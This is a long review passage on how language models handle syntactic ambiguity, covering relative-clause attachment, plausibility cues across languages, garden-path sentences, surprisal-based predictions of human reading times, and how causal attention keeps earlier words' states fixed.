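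### Verbs that call for an explanation

A verb can also change where a later phrase attaches. When people complete "John babysits the children of the musician who…", they mostly describe the musician (e.g. he lives in La Jolla). When the sentence begins "John detests the children of the musician who…", they more often describe the children (e.g. they are arrogant and rude). "Detests" is one of the implicit causality verbs that lead people to look for the cause in the object. Readers therefore expect to learn what about the children makes John detest them, and the relative clause can provide that explanation.

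Davis and van Schijndel (2020), in *Discourse structure interacts with reference but not syntax in neural language models*, tested whether models have this expectation. They trained 25 LSTMs, an older kind of network than the transformer, on 103 million words and compared them with two transformers that other researchers had trained. TransformerXL was trained on the same text as the LSTMs, and GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, on about a billion words.

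Their sentences used grammatical number to show which noun the relative clause attached to. In "The man admired the agent of the rockers who was…", the clause must describe the agent, and with "were" it must describe the rockers. The researchers measured the surprisal of "was" and "were" after verbs like "admired" and after neutral verbs like "worked with". In a second test, they took the 100 most likely words after "who" and calculated the share of the verbs' total probability that went to singular verbs. Each noun was singular in half of the sentences.

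The verb had no reliable effect on either measure, and all the models strongly preferred the nearer noun. The LSTMs never favoured the farther one. TransformerXL favoured it in 25% of the sentences with verbs like "admired" and 27% of the others. GPT-2 XL favoured it in 23% and 9%, a difference in the same direction as people's preferences. The surprisal test used only 12 pairs of sentences from the original human study, each in several variants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

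The same kind of verb clearly affected GPT-2 XL's choice of pronouns. Davis and van Schijndel gave the models thousands of openings such as "the man accused the woman because", built from 246 verbs. The probabilities GPT-2 XL gave to "he" and "she" followed each verb's bias, as people's completions do. TransformerXL's did so only for verbs that put the blame on the subject, and the LSTMs' hardly did so at all. GPT-2 XL had therefore learned which person each verb blames, but this had little or no influence on where it attached a clause.

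To find out where the influence disappeared, the researchers compared the hidden state of "who" with those of the two nouns at each layer. In both transformers, "who" was more similar to the farther noun after verbs like "admired" than after neutral ones. The models' hidden states therefore reflected this distinction, but their output didn't. When "was" or "were" showed which noun the clause described, the earlier layers linked that verb more strongly to the correct noun. In the final layers, TransformerXL linked it to the nearer noun regardless of grammar, and GPT-2 XL showed no preference. Davis and van Schijndel concluded that a preference for nearby words overrides what the models have learned about the sentence. However, a similarity between two hidden states doesn't show that the model uses it.

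There are few results on this question for much larger models. Kamerath and De Santo (2025) returned to it in *Investigating Syntactic Biases in Multilingual Transformers*, using Italian and English sentences that varied in the type of verb and noun in the main clause. The models behaved quite differently from one another and generally still did not capture human preferences.

### Beards, babies and bodyguards

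World knowledge can also help. "The doctor met the son of the woman who had a beard" has the same structure as the sentence about the man, but few women have beards, so the son is more likely to be the one with the beard. In "the interpreter of the judge who was monolingual", the monolingual person must be the judge, because an interpreter needs two languages.

Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Who Relies More on World Knowledge and Bias for Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution*, built a test called MultiWho from such sentences. It has 96 sets in each of six languages. Each set contains an ambiguous sentence, one where plausibility favours the farther noun and one where it favours the nearer noun. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B in all six languages, and 65 native speakers in English only. After each sentence came a question like "Who had a beard?" with the two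 nouns as options. The table shows how often people and models chose the farther noun in English. The last column gives the context effect, which is the second column minus the third.

| | No cue | Cue favours farther noun | Cue favours nearer noun | Context effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 26.8% | 64.1% | 11.5% | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15.4% | 72.6% | 0.0% | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 19.7% | 74.3% | 2.2% | 0.72 |
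| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.7% | 57.5% | 4.6% | 0.53 |

All three models had a stronger default interpretation than the human participants, but plausibility changed the models' interpretations at least as much. On this measure, the models did use context, and Claude and GPT-4o followed the plausibility cue more consistently than the participants did.

Lee and colleagues interpret the same results less favourably, describing the models as rigid and prone to reinforce stereotypes, and the people as flexible enough to accept a woman with a beard. This is partly fair. Some of their cues are stereotypes, such as taking part in a beauty contest, and a model that always follows those will sometimes be wrong about real people. But it isn't a stereotype that interpreters speak more than one language or that babies don't drive cars, so choosing the sensible reading in those cases is correct. The 36% of human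 answers that went against a cue for the farther noun may reflect hasty reading as much as open-mindedness. Lee and colleagues themselves mention the theory that people often settle for a good-enough interpretation.

*Missing the cues* tested eight commercial models from the Claude 3, Claude 3.5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o families on the same kind of English sentence. Without cues, all eight strongly preferred the nearer noun, as people do. When that reading was implausible, the Claude 3.5 models often switched to the farther noun, but the GPT models rarely did. The GPT result is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's 74% in MultiWho. The models' preferences in *Missing the cues* also changed with the prompt format, so differences in prompting may explain why the two studies disagree.

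*Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) found a much sharper contrast between people and language models in Turkish. Turkish puts the relative clause before both nouns, so one test sentence runs roughly "from-reporters running-away model's bodyguard strong-was". Either the fashion model or the bodyguard could be running away, but fashion models have more reason to avoid reporters. Karakaş wrote 40 sentences in which both readings made sense but one was more plausible, and checked the difference in plausibility with separate ratings.

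Excluding outliers left 86 native speakers. They chose the farther noun 26.3% of the time when plausibility favoured the nearer one and 65.2% when it favoured the farther one, a difference of 38.9 percentage points. Across sentences, their choices also correlated with the plausibility ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

For the models, Karakaş compared the average log-probability per token of two continuations, each of which stated one reading. The shares of sentences for which each model preferred the farther noun were:

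| | Cue favours nearer noun | Cue favours farther noun | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 26.3% | 65.2% | +38.9 points |
| Turkish GPT-2 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, adapted to Turkish | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 90% | 70% | −20 points |

These percentages come from small samples. Qwen3's reversal is the difference between 9 of 10 sentences in one condition and 7 of 10 in the other, which is well within chance (*p* = 0.58). With ten sentences per condition, even a shift from 3 to 7 wouldn't be significant by the same test. The two smaller models were tested on 20 sentences per condition, enough to detect a shift as large as the human one, but neither showed one.

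Karakaş also compared how strongly Qwen3 preferred one continuation over the other, and the reversal was significant on that measure. The average preference for the farther noun was 5.74 natural-log units larger when plausibility favoured the nearer noun. This difference is suspiciously large, because it corresponds to a factor of about 300 in probability for each token, far more than one would expect from a mild difference in plausibility between two sensible readings. The two continuations may have differed in probability for some other reason, such as one noun being easier to predict after that sentence. Scoring the same continuations after a neutral sentence would show how much of the preference was there already.

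Karakaş limits the conclusion to the models tested, which don't include the strongest models for Turkish. He also suggests that Turkish might be especially hard because its words carry much of their grammar in chains of suffixes, which a model's tokenizer may split in unhelpful places, and because the clause comes before the nouns it could describe. Instruction tuning may also make a model assign too much probability to one continuation when several are reasonable. The result is a good reason to doubt that English findings hold for other languages, but weak evidence about large models.

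### Having the knowledge and using it

A model that chooses an implausible reading may lack the relevant knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and fail to apply it to the sentence. Blackmore and Stone (2025), in *Can LLMs Disambiguate Grounded Language?*, used a method that tests only the knowledge. They took captions that people had written for photographs, such as "A toddler with eggs in a bowl", and spelled out each reading in plain sentences. They then compared the probability of the same words under the two readings:

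score = ln [ P("in a bowl" | "There is a toddler with eggs. The toddler is") / P("in a bowl" | "There is a toddler with eggs. The eggs are") ]

A positive score favours attaching the phrase to the toddler, and a negative score favours the eggs. The photographs showed which reading was right. The attachment made a difference in 198 captions, and the nearer noun was correct in 116 of them, so always choosing it would be correct 59% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, reached 88.9% accuracy with this method.

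The plausibility score favored the wrong reading of the caption "Dog with head in snow". The score was 3.13, meaning that "in snow" was about 23 times as probable after "The dog is" as after "The head is". Although a dog is more likely than a head to be in snow, all dogs have heads, so nobody would bother to write "with head" unless "in snow" described the head.

To capture this, Blackmore and Stone added a second measure, which compares how likely the caption is to end early:

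score = ln [ P(full stop | "dog with head") / P(full stop | "dog with head in snow") ]

Here the score was −3.32, so a full stop was about 28 times less likely after the short caption than after the complete one. This suggests that the short caption is unfinished and the last phrase belongs to the nearer noun. A simple classifier that combined the two measures reached 93.5%. Nineteen captions can't be resolved without the photograph, so a method that guessed on those and got all the others right would score about 95%. The second measure didn't help VERA, a model trained to rate the plausibility of statements, which scored 92.9% on plausibility alone and 92.4% with both. Llama's gain is about nine captions, so it may be partly luck.

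These scores are much better than those of Karakaş's models, but the two methods set different tasks. Blackmore and Stone's sentences state outright who or what is in the bowl, so the model never has to work out the structure of the caption. Their result shows that even a small model has learned enough about toddlers, eggs and bowls to choose the right reading most of the time, but not that it would do so if the caption appeared in a text and it had to answer a question about it. Software could use this difference by generating the possible readings of an instruction and scoring each one separately, instead of relying on the model's first interpretation.

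The method also can't use the rest of a conversation. It would have to take earlier sentences as input before it could help with the example of the two poachers, who are equally likely to carry a rifle.

### Why the defaults are hard to shift

The simplest explanation for the relative-clause results is that models prefer the nearer noun because nearby words are usually the most useful for prediction. This fits the English results and the final layers of Davis and van Schijndel's transformers. It doesn't explain why ChatGPT attached the phrase to the verb 94% of the time in the hunter stories, although the poacher was nearer, or why Qwen3 chose the farther noun in 16 of the 20 Turkish sentences.

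Some models also lose the preference for the nearer noun in other European languages. *Multilingual Relative Clause Attachment Ambiguity Resolution in Large Language Models* (Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on sentences like "The relative of the actor who drank hated the cameraman", which don't indicate who drank. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the farther noun 23% of the time in English, but 88% in Spanish, 81% in French and 93% in German. GPT-3.5 chose it 28% of the time in English and between 69% and 81% in the other three. A general preference for nearby words can't explain such a large difference between languages.

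On MultiWho, the models mostly preferred the nearer noun in all six languages. Earlier human studies found that English and Chinese speakers prefer the nearer noun, while speakers of Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish prefer the farther one. Lee and colleagues suggest that English-heavy training explains the models' preference. If the models carried their English habits over to other languages, their defaults should be the same in all of them. The table gives the share of ambiguous MultiWho sentences for which each model chose the farther noun, averaged over the three orders in which the researchers presented the options.

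| | People's preference | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | nearer | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Chinese | nearer | 7% | 12% | 26% |
| Japanese | farther | 25% | 33% | 41% |
| Korean | farther | 14% | 28% | 41% |
| Russian | farther | 31% | 48% | 58% |
| Spanish | farther | 25% | 40% | 56% |

Every model chose the farther noun more often in the last four languages than in English, except for Claude in Korean. So the models picked up some of the difference between languages, but in most cases they still didn't choose the farther noun more than half the time. English habits seem to influence their choices in the other languages without fully determining them.

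The human data are also a weak basis for comparison. Only the English participants read the MultiWho sentences, and the sentences in the other languages aren't close translations of the English ones. One study by Lee and colleagues classifies Spanish speakers as preferring the farther noun, while their other study, which relies on a 2015 experiment, classifies them as preferring the nearer one. Whether Gemini's 88% in Spanish is a success depends on which classification is right.

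Older evidence suggests that English isn't the whole cause. Lee and colleagues report in the MultiWho paper that Davis and van Schijndel had also trained networks on Spanish text. Those networks struggled to learn the preference for the farther noun unless the researchers balanced the training examples. English didn't influence these networks, so ordinary Spanish text may contain more attachments to the nearer noun than readers' preferences would suggest. If so, training a model on more Spanish text wouldn't necessarily make it interpret Spanish sentences as Spanish speakers do.

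The wording and format of the question have the clearest effect. GPT-4o took part in both studies by Lee and colleagues, and its default varied widely between them:

| GPT-4o's choice of the farther noun | English | Spanish | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWho | 20% | 40% | 33% | 28% |
| Sentences about the actor who drank | 1% | 22% | 70% | 4% |

MultiWho offered two numbered options, while in the other study the model had to find the relative clause and then name the person it described. The sentences also differed, so the format may not explain the whole gap. Lee and colleagues excluded every answer in which the model identified the wrong clause. This removed 58% of the Japanese answers and 54% of the Korean ones across the five models, so those two columns cover only answers in which the model found the right clause.

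The order of the two options also affected the models' choices within MultiWho. Claude chose the farther noun in 8% of the ambiguous English sentences when that noun was listed first, and in 23% when it was listed second. In Korean, Llama went from 23% to 55% when the researchers reversed the list. Lee and colleagues describe the models as generally consistent across orders, which is true of their overall preference in English but hard to defend for Llama in Korean. A change of 15 or 30 points could hide a real context effect, or create a false one, if a study uses different orders for the two contexts.

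Some of the variation is systematic. Lee and colleagues also compared short clauses like "who drank" with longer ones like "who too frequently drank". Models, like people, chose the farther noun slightly more often when the clause was long. One theory is that people silently give a sentence intonation as they read, and that a long clause sounds better balanced when it attaches to the farther noun. Language models don't use intonation, so they presumably learned the tendency from the way people write.

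Training may also do little to teach models to use earlier sentences for attachment. Blackmore and Stone started with 730 captions that had two possible attachments, and in 532 of them both attachments described the same scene. "Young girls at a pool on a bright sunny day" means much the same whether "on a bright sunny day" describes the girls or the pool. If other kinds of text are similar, a model can predict the next word well without resolving most attachments. Knowing that women rarely have beards helps with prediction in many kinds of sentences, but noticing a second poacher rarely helps. That would explain why plausibility affected the large models in MultiWho much more than the second poacher affected ChatGPT, though no experiment has compared the two cues in the same model.

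## Garden-path sentences: revising a first reading

In a garden-path sentence, the information that helps resolve the ambiguity comes after the ambiguous phrase, not before it as in the stories about poachers. This information is often a single word, and the reader then has to give up an interpretation that was reasonable until that point.

### One sentence, word by word

A standard example is "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Because "hunt" works with or without an object, "the deer" could be either the object of "hunted" or the subject of the main clause. Most readers first take it as the object, since men hunt deer and writers usually put a comma before the main clause in such sentences. But "ran" needs a subject, and "the deer" is the only one available, so "the deer" can't be the object of "hunted". The sentence leaves open what the man was hunting.

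A causal model can't revise its hidden states for "the deer" when it reaches "ran". *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* reports that the abandoned reading still affects the text that follows.

To find out whether a reader has recovered from a misreading, researchers ask "Did the man hunt the deer?" and count "yes" as a mistake. The strictly correct answer is "not necessarily", but a reader can parse the sentence correctly and still reasonably infer that a man who is hunting while a deer runs away is hunting that deer. A high rate of "yes" is therefore evidence of a garden path only if it exceeds the rate for a sentence that gives the same facts without the garden path.

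### How the answer changes as the sentence unfolds

In *Incremental Comprehension of Garden-Path Sentences by Large Language Models*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave models 24 sentences of this type, each in five pieces (for example, "While the man hunted", "the deer", "that was brown and graceful", "ran" and "into the woods"). After each piece, they compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as answers to the question about hunting. They tested GPT-2, RoBERTa, an instruction-tuned Llama 2 and Flan-T5, a Google model that reads its whole input before it starts to write.

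After reading "the deer", Llama 2 and Flan-T5 favoured "yes" when asked whether the deer was hunted, and GPT-2 did so by a smaller margin. "Ran" should have reversed this preference, but all four models still gave "yes" the higher probability at the end of the sentence. They also answered correctly that the deer ran, so they treated it as both the thing hunted and the thing that ran. People responded similarly in the 2001 experiment that supplied the sentences, answering "yes" to the hunting question about 60% of the time and to the running question nearly 90% of the time.

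A comma after "hunted" rules out the wrong structure before the reader reaches "the deer". In the same human experiment, it raised the share of correct answers to the hunting question from 35.4% to 73.4%, a context effect of 0.38. Llama 2, GPT-2 and Flan-T5 also gave significantly more correct final answers with the comma. Llama 2 still favoured "yes" while processing the words about the deer, but its probability of "yes" fell after "ran". It was the only model to switch to the correct reading overall.

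Li and colleagues also trained a probe to recover the grammatical structure of each sentence from the hidden states of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. By the end of the sentence, the probe had moved "the deer" from object to subject in 17% of sentences for GPT-2 and 46% for RoBERTa. With the comma, the figures were 50% and 63%. It makes sense that RoBERTa did better, because a masked model can use "ran" when it computes the states of "the deer". But RoBERTa's answers to the questions were the least like people's, so having the right structure in its hidden states did not lead it to the right answers.

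### Three reasons to say "yes"

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, tested three explanations for the mistake, which can all be true at once:

- Readers attach "the deer" to "hunted" and never fully undo it. If so, "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted" should be easier.
- Readers connect the two because hunting a deer is plausible. If so, replacing "the deer" with "the child" should help.
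- "Hunted" calls for something hunted, and readers use whatever is at hand. If so, they should do better with "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", because a boy can wash himself.

The researchers took about half of their 69 sets of sentences from the 2001 experiment and wrote the rest, for a total of 228 sentences. They asked two questions about each sentence, one about the possible misreading and one simple check such as "Did the deer run into the woods?" Ten people answered each question. Each participant saw one test sentence, a word at a time, and could not reread it. Participants answered 95.4% of the simple questions correctly and 37.0% of the questions about the misreading.

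The results gave some support to all three explanations, but plausibility mattered most. Reordering the clauses clearly helped with the washing sentences and helped somewhat with the implausible ones. For plausible sentences like the one about the deer, the gain was small and not quite significant (*p* = 0.065). Accuracy was barely related to how often a verb takes an object in Wikipedia text, which might have predicted how strongly readers expect one.

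Amouyal and colleagues then gave the same sentences and questions to models from the GPT, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and OLMo families. The three changes generally affected the models' answers in the same direction as people's. o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, had the highest average score at 78%, followed by Gemma 2 27B at 74%. Larger models also matched people more closely in which sentences were hard for them.

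The washing sentences are the best evidence that this isn't just sensible guessing. "The boy washed" means he washed himself, so the correct answer to "Did the boy wash the dog?" is "no". The garden path misled both people and models more in these sentences than in the others.

The researchers also asked models to split each sentence in two. The deer sentence should become "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." A model that writes "The man hunted the deer" has misread the sentence, or at least added something to it. Nearly all the models got over 90% of the reordered sentences right, and all of them did worse on the garden paths. Models were more likely to split a sentence correctly when they gave the correct answer to its question a higher probability. In a random pair of one correctly split and one incorrectly split sentence, that probability was higher for the correctly split one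 about 70% of the time. DALL-E 3, an image generator, made the same kind of mistake and drew a boy washing a dog.

### Seven difficult structures

A follow-up, *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025), compared four kinds of garden path with three other structures that people find hard. The first nests clauses inside each other ("The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat"). The second combines several negatives, as in "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored", which literally means that every head injury can be ignored. The third mentions two similar people, which leads readers to mix them up. The researchers tested 31 models and paired every sentence with an easier version without the difficult structure.

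People averaged 28.3% on the difficult versions. GPT-5, set to low reasoning effort, scored 93.7% on the three other structures but 46.8% on the garden paths. Larger models did not reliably do better on garden paths. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 11 billion parameters scored 65.7%, while the base version with 90 billion scored 33.3%. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that the other structures mainly strain working memory, which models have plenty of, whereas a garden path requires the reader to discard a reading, but they haven't tested this.

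Letting a model reason in writing before it answered also helped less with garden-path sentences than with other kinds. Qwen3 8B gained at least 20 points on sentences with nested clauses and on sentences about similar people, but lost 27 points on sentences like the one about the deer. GPT-5 is a clear exception. The last column of the table adds its published gains from high-effort reasoning to its low-effort scores.

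| Garden path and question | People | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, low effort, easier version | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. (Did the man hunt the deer?) | 13% | 32% | 27% | 87% |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. (Did the policeman see the lights?) | 30% | 45% | 53% | 92% |
| The complex houses married soldiers. (Are there complex houses?) | 19% | 45% | 80% | 81% |
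| The chef hired last month worked overtime. (Did the chef hire someone?) | 42% | 65% | 98% | 94% |

On the first two questions, GPT-5 did about as badly without the garden path. Reordering the deer sentence didn't help o3 or GPT-4.1 either, and people improved only from 13.3% to 19.1%. These questions mostly test what a reader is willing to infer. For example, someone who has seen that the lights were off has arguably seen the lights. The garden path did hurt GPT-5 on the questions about the soldiers and the chef, where removing it raised the score by 35 and 33 points.

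This affects the contrast between 46.8% and 93.7%, a gap of 47 points on the difficult versions. On the easier versions, GPT-5 averaged 64.5% on the garden-path questions and 96.3% on the rest, a gap of 32 points that has nothing to do with garden paths. The garden paths therefore account for only about 15 of the 47 points.

GPT-5, the newest model in the study, is now over a year old. With high effort it answered between 81% and 94% of the garden-path questions as the researchers intended, so we probably can't infer much about the leading models of late 2026 from its low-effort scores. The study included no closed models from Anthropic or Google.

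### Do larger models recover less well?

A model can also show how it read a sentence by how it continues after the words that settle the meaning. Cao and Schuler (2025), in *Are Larger Language Models Better at Disambiguation?*, used sentences that begin like "The householder told the builder that he had arranged to pay". At first, "he had arranged to pay" seems to be what the householder said. But the sentence continues "that the bill was fair", so the earlier words describe the builder. The householder had arranged to pay this builder, and told him that the bill was fair.

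Cao and Schuler cut off 30 garden-path sentences after words like "that the bill" and sampled 50 continuations of each from every model. A model that has revised its first reading should supply a verb for "the bill", such as "was fair". A model that hasn't may write "in two weeks", as if the bill were being paid. A parser classified the continuations, and the researchers found that it was right on 98 of the 100 they checked. Across five families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, Pythia and Llama 2), larger models wrote fewer grammatical continuations than smaller ones (*p* < 0.005).

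Larger models may instead be treating the second "that" as a typing error. Without it, "he had arranged to pay the bill in two weeks" is grammatical. To test this, Cao and Schuler gave the models "The householder had arranged to pay that the bill", which has no obvious grammatical ending. Larger models tended to carry on as if "that" weren't there, for example with "to the landlord". Smaller models tended to ignore the beginning and treat "the bill" as the start of a new clause. So the smaller models' success with the original sentences may come from paying little attention to the earlier words rather than from revising a reading. Ignoring a stray word is often right for real text, where typing errors are common and garden-path sentences like the original ones are rare.

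In another test, the researchers completed the sentences and added "and was proud of himself" or "herself", choosing the people in them so that only one pronoun fitted the correct reading. Larger models again did worse, but the trend was only weakly significant (*p* < 0.1), and the Llama 2 models did about as well as the smaller versions of GPT-2 and OPT.

Cao and Schuler obtained the strong *p*-value in the first test by shuffling the continuations among the models 10,000 times. This rules out luck in the sampling, but the trend could still depend on which models they chose. None of the models was newer than Llama 2, from 2023, and Cao and Schuler say that the trend may reverse in larger ones. Their result is a reason not to assume that size alone solves models' problems with garden-path sentences, but it is only weak evidence that size makes those problems worse.

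The sentences come from a 1992 study in which Altmann and two colleagues tested how referential context affects readers. If a story has already mentioned two builders, "that he had arranged to pay" is a natural way to say which one is meant, just as "with the diamonds" picked out one of two safes. Cao and Schuler gave their models no such story, and Li, Amouyal and their colleagues also tested sentences without preceding context. Adding an earlier sentence that mentions two builders would be an easy way to test whether context can prevent a model's initial misreading.

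### Why people slow down more than models predict

People read the deciding word of a garden path slowly, and models give it a high surprisal. According to surprisal theory, the time a word takes to read rises in proportion to its surprisal. If the theory is right and a model's expectations resemble a reader's, the model's probabilities should predict how much each garden path slows people down. Whether people and models end up with the right reading is a separate question.

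Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, collected reading times from 2,000 people, who pressed a key to reveal each word. The researchers wrote 24 sets of garden paths with the same deciding word in each set:

- "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm"
- "When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm"
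- "The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm"

Each garden-path sentence had an unambiguous version for comparison, such as "The girl who was fed the lamb". The participants also read ordinary sentences, which the researchers used to estimate how much reading time each bit of surprisal adds. They then applied this rate to the garden-path sentences, using surprisal from the smallest GPT-2 and from an LSTM.

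The models correctly predicted that people would slow down, but not by how much. Sentences like "The girl fed the lamb remained" slowed people by 202 milliseconds after the deciding word, while the models predicted about 7. The "attacked" sentences slowed them by 150 milliseconds and the "found" sentences by 64, but the models predicted similar delays for all three. The models also accounted for less than half of the explainable variation between individual garden-path sentences.

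The mismatch is large. According to Timkey and colleagues, each bit of surprisal adds roughly 2 milliseconds of delay, so a difference of about 4 bits predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds. At that rate, a delay of 202 milliseconds would take about 100 bits, so the deciding word would have to be 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable in the garden path than in the clear version.

A larger model probably wouldn't fix this, since Huang and colleagues cite evidence that the models best at predicting words are worse than GPT-2 at predicting people's reading times. The remaining explanations are that people's expectations differ from the models', or that people do something besides predicting, such as reinterpreting the sentence.

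### Two replies from 2026

Timkey and colleagues tested a version of the first explanation, that models keep more readings open than people can. A word's probability is an average over the readings that are still open, weighted by how likely each one is:

P(word) = Σ P(reading) × P(word | reading)

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.95 to the reading in which the girl feeds the lamb and 0.05 to the one in which somebody feeds the lamb to her. If "remained" has a probability of 0.001 under the first reading and 0.1 under the second, its probability is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00595, which is a surprisal of 7.4 bits. In the clear version, where only the second reading is possible, the surprisal is 3.3 bits, so the garden path adds 4.1 bits. For a reader who had already dropped the unlikely reading, the surprisal would be 10 bits, and the garden path would add 6.7. Keeping fewer readings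 open makes garden paths harder, but in this invented case the predicted delay only grows from about 8 milliseconds to about 13.

Real models gave a similar result. Timkey and colleagues used networks that predict a sentence's grammatical structure along with its words, and varied how many partial analyses the networks kept, from 1 to 1,000. The predicted delays were largest with about 2 to 10 analyses, but at every setting they were much smaller than people's. They were still far too small when the researchers deleted every analysis that fitted the correct reading. The networks gave "remained" too high a probability even when the only reading left made it ungrammatical.

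The networks predicted ordinary reading times best when they kept many analyses open, but produced their largest garden-path effects with only a few, so no single limit suits both. This is good evidence that the number of open analyses doesn't explain the gap. Timkey and colleagues think that people also reanalyse the sentence, and cite their own eye-tracking study in support. In that study, surprisal accounted for the delay when readers didn't look back at earlier words, but greatly underestimated how often they did.

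Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, took the opposite approach and removed the mismatch by fine-tuning GPT-2 on Huang and colleagues' garden paths until its surprisal predicted people's reading times. They also penalised changes in the milliseconds of reading time per bit of surprisal, because otherwise the model could have raised that rate by making ordinary words less surprising. They then tested the model on garden paths whose ambiguous verbs and deciding words were not in the fine-tuning data.

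Before this training, the smallest GPT-2 predicted 7% to 19% of the human delay, depending on the type of garden path. Afterwards it predicted 73% to 83% and ranked the three types in the right order. It also got better at predicting reading times for ordinary stories and articles. Training only on sentences like "The girl fed the lamb remained" raised the predicted delay for the "found" sentences from 9.6 to 51.5 milliseconds, so the model had learned something more general than one construction. The training also made it a somewhat worse language model. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 53 to 80 on one set of stories, and its score on a grammar test fell from 82% to 80%.

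Yoshida and colleagues also tested a difficulty that researchers usually attribute to memory. People read "attacked" more slowly in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator". The same training reproduced at most 22% of this delay and usually made the models worse at predicting ordinary reading times. So the method can't make surprisal fit every pattern of reading times, although the researchers leave open whether more training data would change that.

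The result shows that GPT-2's original failure isn't enough to refute surprisal theory, since some language model can come close to the human delays, but it doesn't show that people's expectations are like the retrained model's. If the rate stayed near 2 milliseconds per bit, retraining must have raised the surprisal of the deciding words by dozens of bits, and it is hard to see what in a reader's experience would make those words so unlikely. Yoshida and colleagues point out that reanalysis may still take place, and that a theory that allows any probabilities at all may be impossible to refute.

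One remedy they propose is to accept only models trained on the kind and amount of language that people encounter. That would probably exclude their own model, which learned from reading times. Timkey and colleagues' networks come closer to meeting this condition, since the main ones learned from 100 million words chosen to resemble what a child hears and reads before adulthood. Those networks greatly underestimated how much people slow down.

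## What happens inside the model

People often look back at the earlier words of "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" when "ran" contradicts their first reading. Timkey and colleagues point out that a theory of such repair needs a way to detect that the first analysis has failed, and must account separately for the effort of building the new one. In a causal model, later words can attend to "the deer" again, which resembles looking back, but this doesn't change the hidden state of "the deer".

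### Why earlier words keep their states

In "I need a pen for pigs", the first layer of a causal model adds information from "I", "need" and "a" to the state of "pen", which hardly helps to decide between a writing tool and an enclosure. Later layers use only the same four words, so even in the last layer the state of "pen" is identical to its state in "I need a pen for writing". When the model processes "pigs" and any later words, it can combine them with the stored state of "pen".

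Besides a query and a key, each word has a "value", the information other words receive when they attend to it. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys*, note that a causal model never updates any of the three, and suggest that this makes sentences like "the old man the boat" harder. They designed a model that recomputes half of its keys as the text continues, and it predicted text better than standard models at several sizes. The values stay fixed even in this design, so "pigs" could change how strongly later words attend to "pen" but not what they get from it. They also describe a simpler remedy from earlier work, giving a model the same text twice so that the second copy comes after every clue in the first.

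Unlike causal models, masked models can use later words to revise the state of an earlier one. Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen (2024), in *When Only Time Will Tell*, gave BERT the first word of a sentence, then the first two, and so on, and had it recompute everything each time. They used cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) to measure how far each word's state moved. When "service" followed "This is the public", the state of "public" moved by about 0.41, compared with 0.34 for an ordinary next word. In "The professor noticed the grant gained more attention", the state of "noticed" was at first further from its final value than in a version with "noticed that". The difference almost disappeared one word after "gained". BERT learned from whole sentences, so these fragments were unusual input. The results still fit Başar and colleagues' finding that RoBERTa did better than GPT-2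 on isolated sentences with "must".

### Clues that come too late

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, measured how much fixed states can reduce accuracy. They gave 21 causal models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions about a passage. The models answered 69.3% correctly when the passage came before the question and options, but 54.5% when it came after them, which is about what they scored with no passage. BERT and two related masked models did equally well in both orders.

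Ok and Lee ruled out two other explanations. The models hadn't forgotten the options, since they could repeat them accurately when the passage came last. Unfamiliarity with the format explained little, since five worked examples raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The remaining explanation is that the model's states for the options contain no information from a passage that comes later, so the model has to compare all four options with the passage in its final step.

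To test this, they used activation patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on one text and save the hidden states of certain words.
2. Run it on a second text, but overwrite the states of the corresponding words with the saved ones.
3. Let the model recompute everything that depends on those states, and see whether its output moves towards the output for the first text.

If it does, the states carry information that affects the output, which a probe alone can't show.

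Ok and Lee saved the states of the options from the run with the passage first and inserted them into the run with the passage last, which raised accuracy by 6.0 points. Repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2 points. Neither method closed the full 14.7-point gap, so fixed states may be only part of the cause, or these methods may repair them only partly.

When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the gap shrank to 7.5 points. The words they write come after the whole text, so the models' internal states for those words can take all of it into account. This may partly explain why GPT-5 did much better on garden-path questions with high-effort reasoning.

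### Ambiguous words, layer by layer

When a single word is ambiguous, the clue to its meaning often comes before it, as "grizzly" does in "The grizzly bear caught salmon". Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied such words in three causal models. They wrote sentences using each word in different senses, and at every layer they measured the cosine distance between the word's two hidden states. They also used the "logit lens", which applies the model's final prediction step to an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. This gave a next-word prediction at every layer, so they could measure how much the predictions for the two sentences differed.

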